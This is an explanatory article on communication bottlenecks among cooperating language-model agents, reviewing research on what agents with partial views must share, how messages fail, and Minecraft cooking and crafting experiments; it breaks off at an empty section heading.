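# Communication bottlenecks between cooperating language-model agents: who has what, who is doing what, and what conversation fails to settle

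## What agents with separate views need to tell each other

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model reads a description of the current situation and writes an action. Other software carries out the action, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. People increasingly assign several agents to one job. If each agent sees only part of the job, the agents have to inform each other, and a growing body of research treats this communication as a main limit on what such teams get done. The agents discussed here have the same goal or compatible tasks, so lying and bargaining are not an issue.

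In a kitchen in the video game Minecraft, three agents named Andy, Jill and Bob have to make a baked potato, a rabbit stew and a cake. They have one furnace, which both the potato and the rabbit need, and enough milk for one cake. This example is simplified from a four-agent one in *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of Minecraft tasks for testing how well agents cooperate.

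Each cook acts by writing commands, called tools. One command lists what the agent is carrying, another lists what is in the nearest chest, and another hands an item to a named player. None of the 47 commands that White and colleagues supply lists what someone else is carrying, so an agent has to ask by sending a message, which is text that the software adds to the partner's conversation. Everything the agent takes into account must fit in its context window, the text that the model receives before each step. Jill can take into account that Bob has the carrots only if that text includes the information. Researchers call the cooks' situation partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the task, the environment or its partners' work.

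### Four kinds of information

Agents need to tell each other what each one has, what each one is doing, what the plan is, and how any shared parts of their work are designed. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are in place.

Holdings are the items, data, tools or knowledge that an agent has and others may need. In one run that White and colleagues recorded, three agents were making bread, a baked potato and a cake. Andy needed sugar cane for the cake. His notes correctly identified the missing ingredient but had the wrong supplier, and he asked Jill for it. Jill answered that Andy already had it, but Bob had collected it. Andy went to look for more in a world that had none left, and the run scored zero.

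Activity information is what an agent is doing, has done or is about to do. Even if every cook has all the recipes and a full list of everybody's ingredients, Andy and Jill can both make the rabbit stew, leaving the team with two stews and no cake.

The plan is the sequence of steps, which in a kitchen is the recipe. In another recorded run, two agents, Andy and Jill, had to make a campfire. Andy had the recipe and Jill had the coal. Both agents knew where the coal was, and Andy wrote that Jill had it. But Jill didn't have the recipe and didn't know that coal would be enough. Jill concluded that they also needed charcoal, and the pair went looking for things they didn't need.

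Agents whose work must fit together also need to tell each other their design decisions. Cooks can easily overlook this because most dishes stand alone. But if a meal has to go out on one tray, cooks who know the recipes, who has what and who is cooking what can still choose plates that are too big to fit on it together. Programmers often have this problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one coding agent that writes a lookup function returning a list, while another writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary (a set of labelled entries). The two pieces merge without conflicts but do not work together.

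### Facts, estimates and questions

Agents can discuss the right question without sharing the information needed to answer it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can honestly report only a 50% chance that they match, whatever it saw. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help the agents, but they can find out whether the connectors match by telling each other the types.

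They measure the damage as a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here Y is the answer, S is what the agents already share, P is the set of probabilities they report, and U is all their private evidence. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains. For the connectors, the first term is log 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and the second is zero, so the reports lose all the information that the private evidence gives about the answer. Estimates can be enough in other cases. When three agents each read a separate noisy sensor on the same machine, and the errors are independent, a correct formula recovers the exact joint probability from their individual estimates. Estimates work less well for compatibility questions, because neither half of the evidence is informative alone. On 60 test cases that matched orders to products, pooling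 estimates gave 44 right answers, and forwarding the underlying specifications gave 60.

Agents must also work out which facts to send. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and its partner knows which entry matters. If the table holder has to speak first, it needs a message whose length grows in proportion to K. If the partner asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the answer takes one, for a total of seven bits when the table has 64 entries. With messages capped at 64 tokens (word fragments), asking first gave 100 right answers out of 100, compared with 74 when the holder sent as many entries as would fit. Asking first lost its advantage once a compact code let the whole table fit in one message.

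An agent that has not seen its partner's recipe cannot know which of the things it has matter. In a kitchen it can list them all, but a large codebase contains too much to list, so one of the agents has to ask.

### Interference

Interference occurs when one agent's action duplicates, blocks, overwrites or undoes another's. Two agents duplicate work if each makes a rabbit stew when only one is needed. Blocking can be temporary or permanent. If Bob is cooking rabbit in the only furnace, Andy has to wait to cook his potato, but if a cook uses up the milk on something else, the cake can no longer be made.

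Overwriting means replacing a partner's work with one's own. For coding agents that take turns on the same files, Mediratta and colleagues define it as the second agent removing at least half of the lines that the first added on the previous turn. Undoing means removing a partner's work without replacing it. On the Minecraft building tasks, White and colleagues saw one agent place a layer of stone and the others destroy it. The two forms can overlap. Mediratta and colleagues also count a "redo", in which one agent deletes at least three of its partner's lines and the partner restores them on its next turn. These counts are based only on changes to the text, so an agent that rewrites every line but preserves what the code does would still count as overwriting.

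The forms differ a good deal in what they cost. A second stew wastes some minutes. Nobody gets the milk back.

### Talking and watching

Agents can sometimes stay out of each other's way without sending messages. Explicit communication is an act whose purpose is to inform, such as a message. In implicit coordination, an agent infers what its partner is doing from the partner's actions or the state of the environment, and adjusts its own work to fit. A human programmer does this when they read a colleague's recent changes, guess which files the colleague will work on next, and leave those files alone. Ordinary actions can also inform a partner. For example, an agent that sees a rabbit in the furnace can infer that its partner is making the stew.

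In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) use a mathematical model of a team with one shared reward to identify two cases in which communication makes no difference to how well the team can do. In the first, each agent can identify the full state of the world from its own observations. In the second, the agents observe nothing at all, so they have nothing to tell each other.

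In the cases between these, the agents can identify the state only by pooling their observations, or cannot identify it even then. Finding the team's best policy without communication is then NEXP-complete, which puts it in a class whose hardest problems provably take exponential time. With free communication, the problem is no harder than planning for a single agent, because no policy beats having every agent share everything it observes, and a team that does this can act as a single agent.

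The model generously assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error, and that every agent remembers all of them. It also assumes that the team or its designer can work out a joint policy beforehand, but language-model agents that have just met have no such policy. Three cooks who can all see the whole kitchen, but have agreed on nothing, may still walk to the furnace at the same moment. Agents can therefore coordinate by watching alone only when the relevant facts are visible in time and their partners' next moves follow from those facts. Jill can tell from the chest that the milk is gone, but she can't see who took it or whether that agent is making the cake.

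### Channels

A channel is the way messages pass between agents, including when and how they are delivered. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare three common types in *Silo-Bench*, a set of tasks that splits data among up to 100 agents. An agent can message a named recipient directly, broadcast to everyone, or write to a shared file that the others may read.

Direct conversations, broadcasts and shared files each have a weakness. Conversations in the Minecraft tasks involve two agents at a time, so Bob doesn't learn what Andy and Jill settle until somebody starts another conversation. A broadcast reaches Bob, but it also puts every message into every agent's context window, relevant or not. A shared file lets an agent post information without knowing who needs it, but other agents have to open the file to see it. Bob could have put "sugar cane: Bob" on a common list without knowing that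 Andy was looking for it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this approach to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs left data in a common space and picked it up by content, without naming each other.

A message also helps only if the recipient reads it. The Minecraft software adds each incoming message directly to the recipient's conversation, so it is in the model's input at the next step. Mediratta and colleagues gave their coding agents either one shared file or a private inbox for each agent, and in both cases an agent had to decide to check for messages.

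Messages that are delivered automatically can still arrive too late to prevent a conflict. The agents in *Silo-Bench* act simultaneously in rounds, and what an agent writes in one round becomes visible at the start of the next. Under that rule, two cooks could both announce that they are taking the furnace, and both take it, before either reads the other's announcement.

### Why split the work at all

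All of this trouble would vanish if one agent did everything. There are three usual reasons for not doing that.

Liu and colleagues start from the fact that context windows are finite, so some jobs involve more text than one model can read. Windows have grown to millions of tokens, but the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length. Dividing a job among agents can also save time. Three cooks, for example, can in principle gather ingredients in a third of the time one cook would need.

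A project may also involve several agents because the requests come from different people. Mediratta and colleagues look at programmers who share a body of code and each give a task to their own agent, perhaps without knowing about the others. One agent could do all the work only if somebody first collected all the requests, and in an organisation with thousands of programmers, collecting them would become a bottleneck. Longer context windows and faster models weaken the case for choosing to split work, but they do much less to remove the need for several agents when tasks arrive separately.

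### The price of a message

Researchers were studying the trade-off between communicating less and coordinating better decades before language models. In *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, Durfee and Lesser (1987) had programs summarise their own plans, exchange the summaries selectively and build up a partial picture of what the whole network was doing. Because channels were slow and had limited capacity, that picture could be incomplete, out of date or inconsistent. Durfee and Lesser's follow-up, *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, considers what an agent should do when its plan changes. The agent can put time and effort into revising the shared plans, or it can carry on predictably with slightly outdated ones, which is sometimes better.

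*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) gives a one-line rule for when an agent should speak. It describes teams of software helicopter pilots in a military simulator, whose early failures resembled those in the kitchen. In one, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.

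Let B be the team's benefit from finishing a joint step in good order, C_c the cost of a message, C_mt the cost of miscoordination, and τ the probability that the others do not already know the fact. Speaking is worth B − C_c, and silence is worth B − τ·C_mt. An agent should therefore speak when

τ · C_mt > C_c

In good visibility, the pilots didn't report passing a waypoint, because the others had probably seen it and it mattered little if they hadn't. They did report enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen those too, because missing them would have been very harmful. The same reasoning applies to the milk. Suppose there is an even chance that the other cooks haven't noticed Andy taking it, and that a failed cake would waste ten minutes. Silence then wastes five minutes on average, while a message takes ten seconds, so Andy should tell them.

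The numbers in the inequality are hard to estimate. Tambe's system used only rough values (low, medium, high) for the probabilities and took the costs from its designers. Pynadath and Tambe later found that it tended to send more messages than necessary across a significant range of conditions. The inequality also assumes that a fact, once sent, is known. That was reasonable for pilots whose messages had a fixed format, giving the speaker, the plan to abandon and the position of the tank. Language-model agents, however, write ordinary prose. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a designer can count only on messages being close to the expected form most of the time, and that meanings can drift over several exchanges with no obvious error at any single step. Making sure that both sides mean the same thing by the same words, which linguists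 call grounding, takes additional effort that the inequality leaves out.

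## What it means for communication to be the bottleneck

Communication is the bottleneck for a team of agents if supplying the missing information, or supplying it in time, would raise the team's success more than improving any other factor, such as the model, the tools or the time allowed. A team can also fail because the model misreads the recipe or time runs out. Communication can therefore be poor without being the bottleneck. If Andy burns everything he puts in the furnace, the team will fail to make the stew even if he learns sooner who has the rabbit.

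Many experiments show only that a team does worse than one agent on the same work. The coordination gap is the single agent's success rate minus the team's. A gap means that dividing the work lowered the success rate, but the cause could be that nobody sent certain facts, that an agent ignored facts it received, or that the software could not combine two good halves.

### The single agent as a ceiling

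In the single-agent baseline, one agent gets all the information and does all the work. This is a natural ceiling because, as Pynadath and Tambe proved, a team with free communication does best by sharing everything and acting as one agent. Any team that shares only some of what it knows could share everything instead. Each agent could then work out which messages its partners would have sent and act exactly as before, so the team would do no worse.

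The single agent in that proof also controls every team member's actions at every step, which real baselines often can't do. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. One agent given all the roles and items completed 28.6% of the tasks, while teams running the same model completed 52.0%, a coordination gap of minus 23.4 points. Each agent takes one action per round, so the lone agent presumably ran out of rounds. The teams still had room to communicate better, since success rose to 60.0% when one member could read every message and direct the others.

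### Dividing up the gap

Researchers look for the source of a gap by changing the conditions one at a time. Mediratta and colleagues did this with pairs of coding agents, which had a gap of 46 points on one set of tasks. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this table uses made-up numbers for two cooks, Andy and Jill. They each have a recipe and share one kitchen, and a meal counts only if both dishes come out right.

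| Condition | What the cooks have | Meals completed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | Their own recipes, working at the same time | 30 |
| Channel | The same, plus messages | 42 |
| Communication oracle | A channel, plus the partner's recipe word for word | 60 |
| Hand-off | No messages; Jill starts when Andy has finished | 68 |
| Single-agent baseline | One cook with both recipes and all the ingredients | 80 |

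When the cooks can communicate, the team completes 38 fewer meals than the single cook. It makes up 18 of those meals when the experimenters give each cook the partner's recipe. The cooks could have sent each other that information, but they left it out, garbled it or sent it too late.

The other 20 meals are harder to attribute to a cause. Both cooks now know what has to be made, but they still have to agree on who uses the furnace first, which isn't in the partner's recipe. Some of the 20 may therefore also be failures of communication. A communication oracle supplies the partner's requirement but not activity information or design decisions, so the remaining gap doesn't isolate the causes other than communication.

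With the hand-off, Jill doesn't need to hear what Andy is doing, because he has stopped and she can see the result. In the example, the hand-off adds 38 meals to the silent pair's total, while messages add only 12, so most of the silent pair's trouble comes from working at the same time. But the hand-off loses the time that working in parallel would save, and Andy may use up the milk before Jill can say she needs it.

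These figures are not enough to determine whether communication is the bottleneck, because the table doesn't show the effect of changing other factors. Suppose a stronger model would raise the ordinary team's total from 42 meals to 50, and doubling the time would raise it to 45. Supplying the recipes raises it more than either, so communication would be the bottleneck. If the stronger model raised the total to 65 instead, communication would not be the bottleneck, even though every number in the table would be the same. Any conclusion about the bottleneck therefore applies only to the improvements that somebody has tried.

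The shares also depend on the order in which experimenters add things. Shu and colleagues gave a human-written plan to teams that could not send messages, and the success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.6%. They suggest that the agents kept to the plan after its assumptions had failed because they could not check on each other or repair it. A team that can talk might well gain from the same plan. If so, the plan's effect would depend on whether the team could already send messages when it received the plan.

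### Taking messages away and improving them

Many tests remove a communication channel because that is easier than improving it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of three agents in a survival game that rewards joint actions, such as two agents mining the same rock at the same moment. On the hardest setting, a team running Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward. That fell to 5.3% without messages, 13.1% without the agents' private notes, and 9.7% with the model's reasoning cut to the minimum. Removing messages was also the most damaging change for a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B.

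These results show that the teams relied on the messages they had, but not how much better messages would help. AgentWorld reports figures for both. Switching off messages lowered scores by 29 points, whereas putting one well-informed agent in charge raised them by 8. Withholding the game's documentation lowered scores by 25 points on a subset of the tasks, nearly as much as switching off messages. Shu and colleagues treat the 60% as an upper bound on what communication can do, but the agent in charge read only what the others had chosen to write, so the test did not show how much the facts they left out would have helped.

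*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the definition, although it studies an agent and a simulated user instead of two agents. The user knows the full details of a programming task, and the agent has to ask for them. Putting the whole specification in the agent's first prompt instead raised productivity scores by a factor of 2.3 to 10.6. The weakest of the three agents, GPT-5-mini, went from 0.031 to 0.329. The other two models each scored 0.135 without the specification, so giving GPT-5-mini the information helped more than replacing it with either of them would have, which is the kind of comparison the definition requires.

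### Equal budgets and luck

Letting agents communicate also adds computation. If K agents talk for T rounds, they make about K × T calls to the model, where a single agent may make one. Extra calls can help even without communication, because a majority vote over several independent attempts tends to beat one attempt. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed earlier results on 14 combinations of model and test. One attempt averaged 67.0% accuracy, and five agents debating averaged 71.5%. A vote among five agents that never communicated averaged 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

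Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the comparison as

p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B_A)] + [f(B_A) − p_G]

Here p_A is the team's accuracy, p_G is the accuracy of one attempt, and f(B_A) is the best accuracy that agents can reach without communicating on the team's budget B_A. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of the extra computation. The equation is true by arithmetic, so it does not identify causes, and neither does the invented kitchen example. In practice nobody knows f(B_A), so researchers have to use the best baseline available. They can credit communication with a gain only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. They can rule out a gain if a baseline that used no more resources does as well as the team.

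In those debates every agent read the same question, so no message could contain new evidence. When the evidence is split, voting is a weaker alternative to communication because no voter has all of it, but gains from extra computation can still be mistaken for gains from communication. One control is a placebo channel, which delivers messages with mismatched content. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried this with an open-weight model on a task with split evidence. The team with real messages scored below both the placebo team and chance.

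When a gap is divided into steps, the small ones may also be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compares two ways for customer-service agents to learn of each other's failed attempts. In one run, the design in which agents looked up the record themselves led by 18 points, a statistically significant difference. In a second run with a different random seed, it trailed by 3 points. Variation of that size could easily account for the 12 meals credited to messages in the invented kitchen.

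### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

Even if supplying the information helps most, it is still unclear why the agents had not supplied it to each other. Chu and Shen list three requirements a team must meet. Sufficiency means the form of the messages preserves what the joint answer needs. Selection means the agents find and send the relevant evidence. Utilization means the recipient correctly uses what it receives.

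The experiments use tasks with exact answers. Two or three agents hold private evidence, and a final model reads their messages and predicts yes or no. For comparison, the same model also answers with all the private evidence, much like a single-agent baseline. The cases are synthetic and the models are small (Qwen3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a smaller Gemma model). In most conditions the agents only choose which facts to send, and software copies the values, so the agents can't misquote them. The agents also don't act in a shared environment, so they can't interfere with each other's actions. The mathematical limits below apply to any model, but the error rates may be quite different for larger models that write freely.

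#### Sufficiency

Chu and Shen score a forecast by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A correct forecast of 100% has a loss of zero, while a forecast of 50% always has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

As before, Y is the answer, S the shared information and U all the private evidence. P* is the list of reported probabilities, each exactly right given what that agent has seen. R*(Z) is the lowest average log loss that anyone can reach knowing S and some further information Z. The reporting loss is

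R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The right-hand side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the private evidence would still reveal about the answer to a reader who already has the shared information and the reports. The lowest average log loss equals the remaining uncertainty, so the left-hand side is the entropy difference given earlier, H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U). Anyone who has S and U can calculate P*, so the second term equals H(Y | S, U, P*). The difference is then the mutual information by definition. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the reports already contain everything useful in the evidence.

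For the two connectors, a reader who sees only two honest 50% reports can only answer 50%, and so loses log 2 nats. A reader who knows both connectors' types loses nothing. More accurate estimates would not reduce the first reader's loss.

More discussion of the estimates would not help either. In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) describe the same trap with two people who each see a private coin flip. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, and they can go on agreeing forever without learning anything. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this false consensus cannot arise when the private pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

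Noisy sensors with independent errors meet that condition. To combine their reports, write each one as odds, O₁ to Oₙ, and let O_S be the odds from the shared information alone. The joint odds are

(O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_S^(n − 1)

Every report already includes the shared information, so multiplying the reports counts it n times, and the division removes the extra counts. Suppose a shared inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 that a machine is faulty, and three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying these gives 343 to 1, which is far too high. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds, about 38 to 1. In Chu and Shen's sensor task, this rule recovered the exact answer for both Qwen models in all 32 patterns of readings, while averaging the reports and multiplying them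 without the division both did worse.

The task of matching orders to products fails the condition, and pooling estimates there gave 16 wrong answers out of 60. Both Qwen models calculated their own probabilities exactly in that task, so the 16 errors come from the form of the report. Chu and Shen also built nine versions of another task with different reporting losses. The larger Qwen model's penalty for pooling estimates was within 0.02 nats of the predicted loss in all nine. The smaller model's penalty was further from the prediction because that model made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

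#### Selection

When agents took turns discussing those same orders and products, instead of following a fixed rule for sending facts, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 right out of 60. Every error came from a conversation in which a needed fact was missing, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The instructions contributed to the errors because they included advice that the first speaker send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have taken 19 tokens and the limit was 21.

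Selection is hardest when the sender doesn't know what its partner needs. In the lookup task, one agent has a table of K yes-or-no entries and its partner knows which entry matters. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain why a table holder that speaks first must send at least K bits, enough to send the whole table. There are 2ᴷ possible tables but fewer than 2ᴷ messages shorter than K bits, so with shorter messages two different tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if the partner needs that entry, its answer will be wrong for one of them.

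Allowing some errors reduces the number of bits the message needs, but that number still grows in proportion to K, the number of entries. A short proof in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows this by measuring how much the message must reveal about each entry. If the partner may be wrong with probability ε, the message needs at least K × (1 − h(ε)) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For 64 entries and a 1% error rate, that is about 59 bits, compared with seven bits and no errors if the partner asks first.

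In Chu and Shen's lookup experiment, asking first which entry was needed beat sending entries blindly, because only seven entries fitted under the 64-token cap. Those seven included the needed entry in 29 of 100 cases, and the reader had to guess in the rest. When everyone knew from the start which entry mattered, both methods scored 100, so the advantage of asking came from the sender not knowing which entry was needed. Writing the table in hexadecimal, which packs four entries into each character, also removed the advantage. A 64-entry table and the question then took at most 33 tokens, whereas the table alone took 460 in the original format.

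The language models did worse than the fixed rule when they chose the entries themselves. The larger Qwen model sent 4.9 entries on average, and the needed entry arrived in only 19 cases out of 100. The smaller one sent 2.8 on average, and the needed entry arrived in only 10.

Having an agent ask for what it needs helps only if it sends the question. In 32 of 50 exchanges, Gemma's question never reached the table holder, usually because Gemma sent an empty message. Gemma got 35 answers right this way, compared with 37 when the table holder sent entries without first receiving a question. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the question and the needed entry arrived. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes left out the question, and in 17 of the 18 resulting errors the answering agent was completely certain of its wrong answer.

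#### Utilization

A model can receive a complete message and still answer incorrectly. In one test, a table of 1,024 entries in hexadecimal fitted within a 256-token cap and reached the larger Qwen model in full, but the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with the reasoning allowance raised from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, it answered all 25 correctly. More reasoning removed every error in these cases without any change to the messages, though 25 cases is a small sample.

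Asking first also gave 25 right answers, without the larger allowance. It delivered 28 tokens per case, compared with about 244 for the full table. But each agent had to reason about what to send, and the whole exchange used roughly 42,600 tokens of computation, eight times as many as reading the table in one go.

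## Who has what: the Minecraft experiments

White and colleagues conclude from their Minecraft experiments that many of the bottlenecks are in telling each other which agent already has what and in keeping out of each other's way. Unlike Chu and Shen's agents, theirs share a world, so they can use up each other's milk and knock down each other's walls. Sharing a world is closer to real teamwork, but it gives a team many more ways to fail, so it is harder to show that communicating who has what is the main problem.

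### Cooking, crafting and construction

The benchmark, MineCollab, has three kinds of task. Crafting tests most directly whether agents can work out who has what, because the software divides the materials among them before the task starts. In one example from the project's documentation, *MineCollab & Running tasks*, one agent has pink dye, the other has black wool, and they have 300 seconds to make pink wool. In some tasks the software also stops an agent from looking up the crafting plan, so the agent has to get the steps from its partner.

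The cooking agents start on a farm with crops, animals, a furnace and a chest of scarcer goods such as milk. They collect most of their ingredients during the run, so who has what keeps changing. White and colleagues require one agent to hold every dish at the end. In a harder variant, Hell's Kitchen, an agent might have the recipe for a baked potato but be assigned to make a cake.

Builders share a blueprint, but one may have only stone and the other only wood, each with the matching tools. Their score measures how closely the building matches the blueprint, while a cooking or crafting run scores either one or zero.

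White and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024. They made the last one in the table by training the small Llama model on successful runs of the large one.

| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 18% | 28% | 20% |

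The cooking and crafting figures are averages over teams of two to five agents. Construction teams had two agents, and some of their difficulty came from the complexity of the buildings. GPT-4o's score fell from 36% on the simplest floor plans to 27% on those with the most rooms, though Claude's stayed at 39%.

### From two agents to five

White and colleagues found that larger teams did worse, although in principle they should do better, since each agent has no more to do and less ground to search. Success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to under 30% with five. These figures cover several models and both cooking and crafting, so the highest and lowest may come from different models. In two-agent cooking, Claude completed 80% of the tasks, GPT-4o 63% and Llama 70B 47%. Averaged over all team sizes, they completed 64%, 40% and 36%.

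Some of the fall is arithmetic. A larger team usually has more dishes to make, and one failed dish fails the whole run. Suppose that a team makes one dish per agent and that every dish succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. If two agents succeed 90% of the time, then

p² = 0.90, so p ≈ 0.95 and p⁵ ≈ 0.77

If five cooks each failed at their dish 5% of the time and never got in each other's way, the team would complete all five dishes 77% of the time. For the team's success rate to drop to 30%, each dish would have to fail about 21% of the time.

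The assumptions are rough. In the published examples, menus grow from two dishes for two cooks to four dishes for four cooks, but one team of four had only three dishes. Crafting teams make a single item whatever their size, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. Dishes also differ in difficulty. The test menus use only six foods, so if dishes are chosen at random without repeats, a cake appears on a third of two-dish menus and five-sixths of five-dish menus. But even if the cake caused every failure, the five-dish success rate would be 75%, hardly different from 77%.

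Gathering the food in one place could matter more. Two agents need one delivery to get everything into a single inventory, and five need four. If every failure happened during a delivery, five agents would succeed 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A shared cause of failure, such as a model that keeps misusing a command, would instead push the prediction above 77%, because it tends to spoil several dishes in the same run and leaves more runs without a failure.

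For a team that starts at 90%, extra dishes and deliveries leave at least 36 points of the fall unexplained. For weaker teams, the same formula lowers Claude's 80% to 57%, GPT-4o's 63% to 32% and Llama's 47% to 15%. GPT-4o and Llama would end up near or below 30% even if the extra teammates caused no confusion, so only the best teams' fall needs a further explanation.

The rule that agents talk in pairs is a good candidate for explaining the drop in success among larger teams. A cook who wants to tell four others about the milk needs four conversations, and the software slows each one down while either agent is acting. The number of pairs that can misunderstand each other also rises from one in a team of two to ten in a team of five. If each pair has a 10% chance of a misunderstanding that ruins the task, five agents succeed 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, which is close to the reported result.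 The match is only suggestive, because larger teams would also queue longer for the furnace. White and colleagues didn't test letting agents broadcast to the whole team, which would help distinguish these explanations. If broadcasting restored the larger teams' success rate, much of the drop would be due to the software rather than the models.

Larger teams don't always do worse. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents fetched items around a simulated house. They could broadcast messages, and one led the team. Teams of three GPT-3.5 agents took 93 steps on average, teams of five took 80 and teams of seven took 43. Teams of nine took 61, perhaps because of crowding. The number of chores stayed the same as the team grew, whereas MineCollab cooking tasks with more agents usually require more dishes.

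### Passing on a plan

White and colleagues' other main result is that success drops by over 15% when agents have to explain a plan to each other. The paper's abstract puts the drop at "as much as 15%", and the abstract of a later version, *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, at "up to" 15%. Results for individual models are more uneven than these phrases imply. The table lists the number of successful runs for each model, and the cooking counts are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

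| Model | Cooking: both agents have recipes | Cooking: one lacks them | Cooking: both lack them | Crafting: full plan | Crafting: partial plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 11 |

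For the three larger models together, cooking success fell from 67% to 61% when at least one agent lacked the recipes, and crafting success fell from 52% to 45%. White and colleagues write that having to pass on a plan hurt every model at both cooking and crafting, but GPT-4o cooked better when neither agent had the recipes, and Llama 70B's crafting barely changed.

These samples are small. Claude's drop in cooking, from 92% to 67% when neither agent had the recipes, is based on three failures in 18 runs. If those failures were distributed at random, at least two would occur in the six runs without recipes about a quarter of the time. Hell's Kitchen also changes the scoring. Each agent has to finish with its own dish, and no agent has to collect them all, which may offset some of the difficulty of missing recipes.

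Plan length doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. White and colleagues grade crafting tasks by depth, with deeper tasks needing more intermediate steps. The three larger models completed 49% of the shallowest tasks, 56% of the middle ones and 44% of the deepest. Having to explain a plan may still lower performance, but these runs can't establish that it does so by 15%.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

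The claim about holdings comes mainly from reading transcripts. The clearest example is the run in which Andy asked Jill for sugar cane that Bob had collected. Bob had just asked Jill to give Andy the sugar cane too, so he apparently didn't know he was carrying it. He could have found out with a single call to the command that lists an agent's own inventory. Better communication channels would not have been enough to get this cake made unless an agent had also checked who had the sugar cane.

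In the campfire run, Jill had the coal but did not have the plan, and Andy never asked her for the coal. Either the plan or a request would have been enough.

Andy and Jill failed to make a compass because Andy again lacked part of the plan. Jill had the plan and knew that a compass took four iron ingots, but Andy couldn't work that out from what she wrote and tried to make it with two.

The builders who destroyed a teammate's layer of stone had the blueprint and a command that lists missing blocks, so they could check what the building should look like. They seem to have lacked activity information, such as whose layer it was and whether that agent had finished with it. White and colleagues noticed that agents undid earlier work more often when they had more to remember, so forgetting may have contributed as much as the agents' failure to tell each other what they were doing.

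Two agents trying to make a bookshelf told each other what they had, but neither worked out that they already had enough books between them. A bookshelf takes six planks and three books. One agent had two books, and Jill had announced that she had another. But the planning command counts only the inventory of the agent that calls it, so it listed materials for making a third book, including sugar cane and rabbit hide. The agent with two books then sent Jill to look for sugar cane.

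In another run, Andy gave Jill gold nuggets for a golden carrot, and Jill handed three back so they would both have some. They knew who had what, but they hadn't settled who would do the crafting.

The sugar cane run is the only one of these six whose outcome clearly depended on a mistake about who had what. White and colleagues don't report how often each kind of mistake occurred, and the examples may not be typical. According to *MineCollab & Running tasks*, the saved logs keep only the last 15 messages of a run, so a reader often can't see where a mistake began.

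Agents make similar mistakes in runs that succeed. White and colleagues kept only successful runs for their training data on crafting. In one of these, an agent announced that it had a fishing rod and some carrots, then checked its inventory and found a plank and some string. The agent corrected itself, and its partner supplied what was missing. Counting such errors only in failed runs would therefore overstate how much they contribute to failure.

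In White and colleagues' one experiment on messages, removing them lowered Llama 70B's success on a set of crafting tasks from 36% to zero. But the materials for these tasks start in different agents' inventories, so one would expect a team without messages to fail, whatever kind of message helped most. Removing the agents' notes, in which the model summarises past events every 15 steps, lowered success to 12%, so memory mattered too. White and colleagues didn't test the claim directly, which would mean showing every agent all the inventories at each step and measuring how much success rose.

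### Six kinds of unhelpful message

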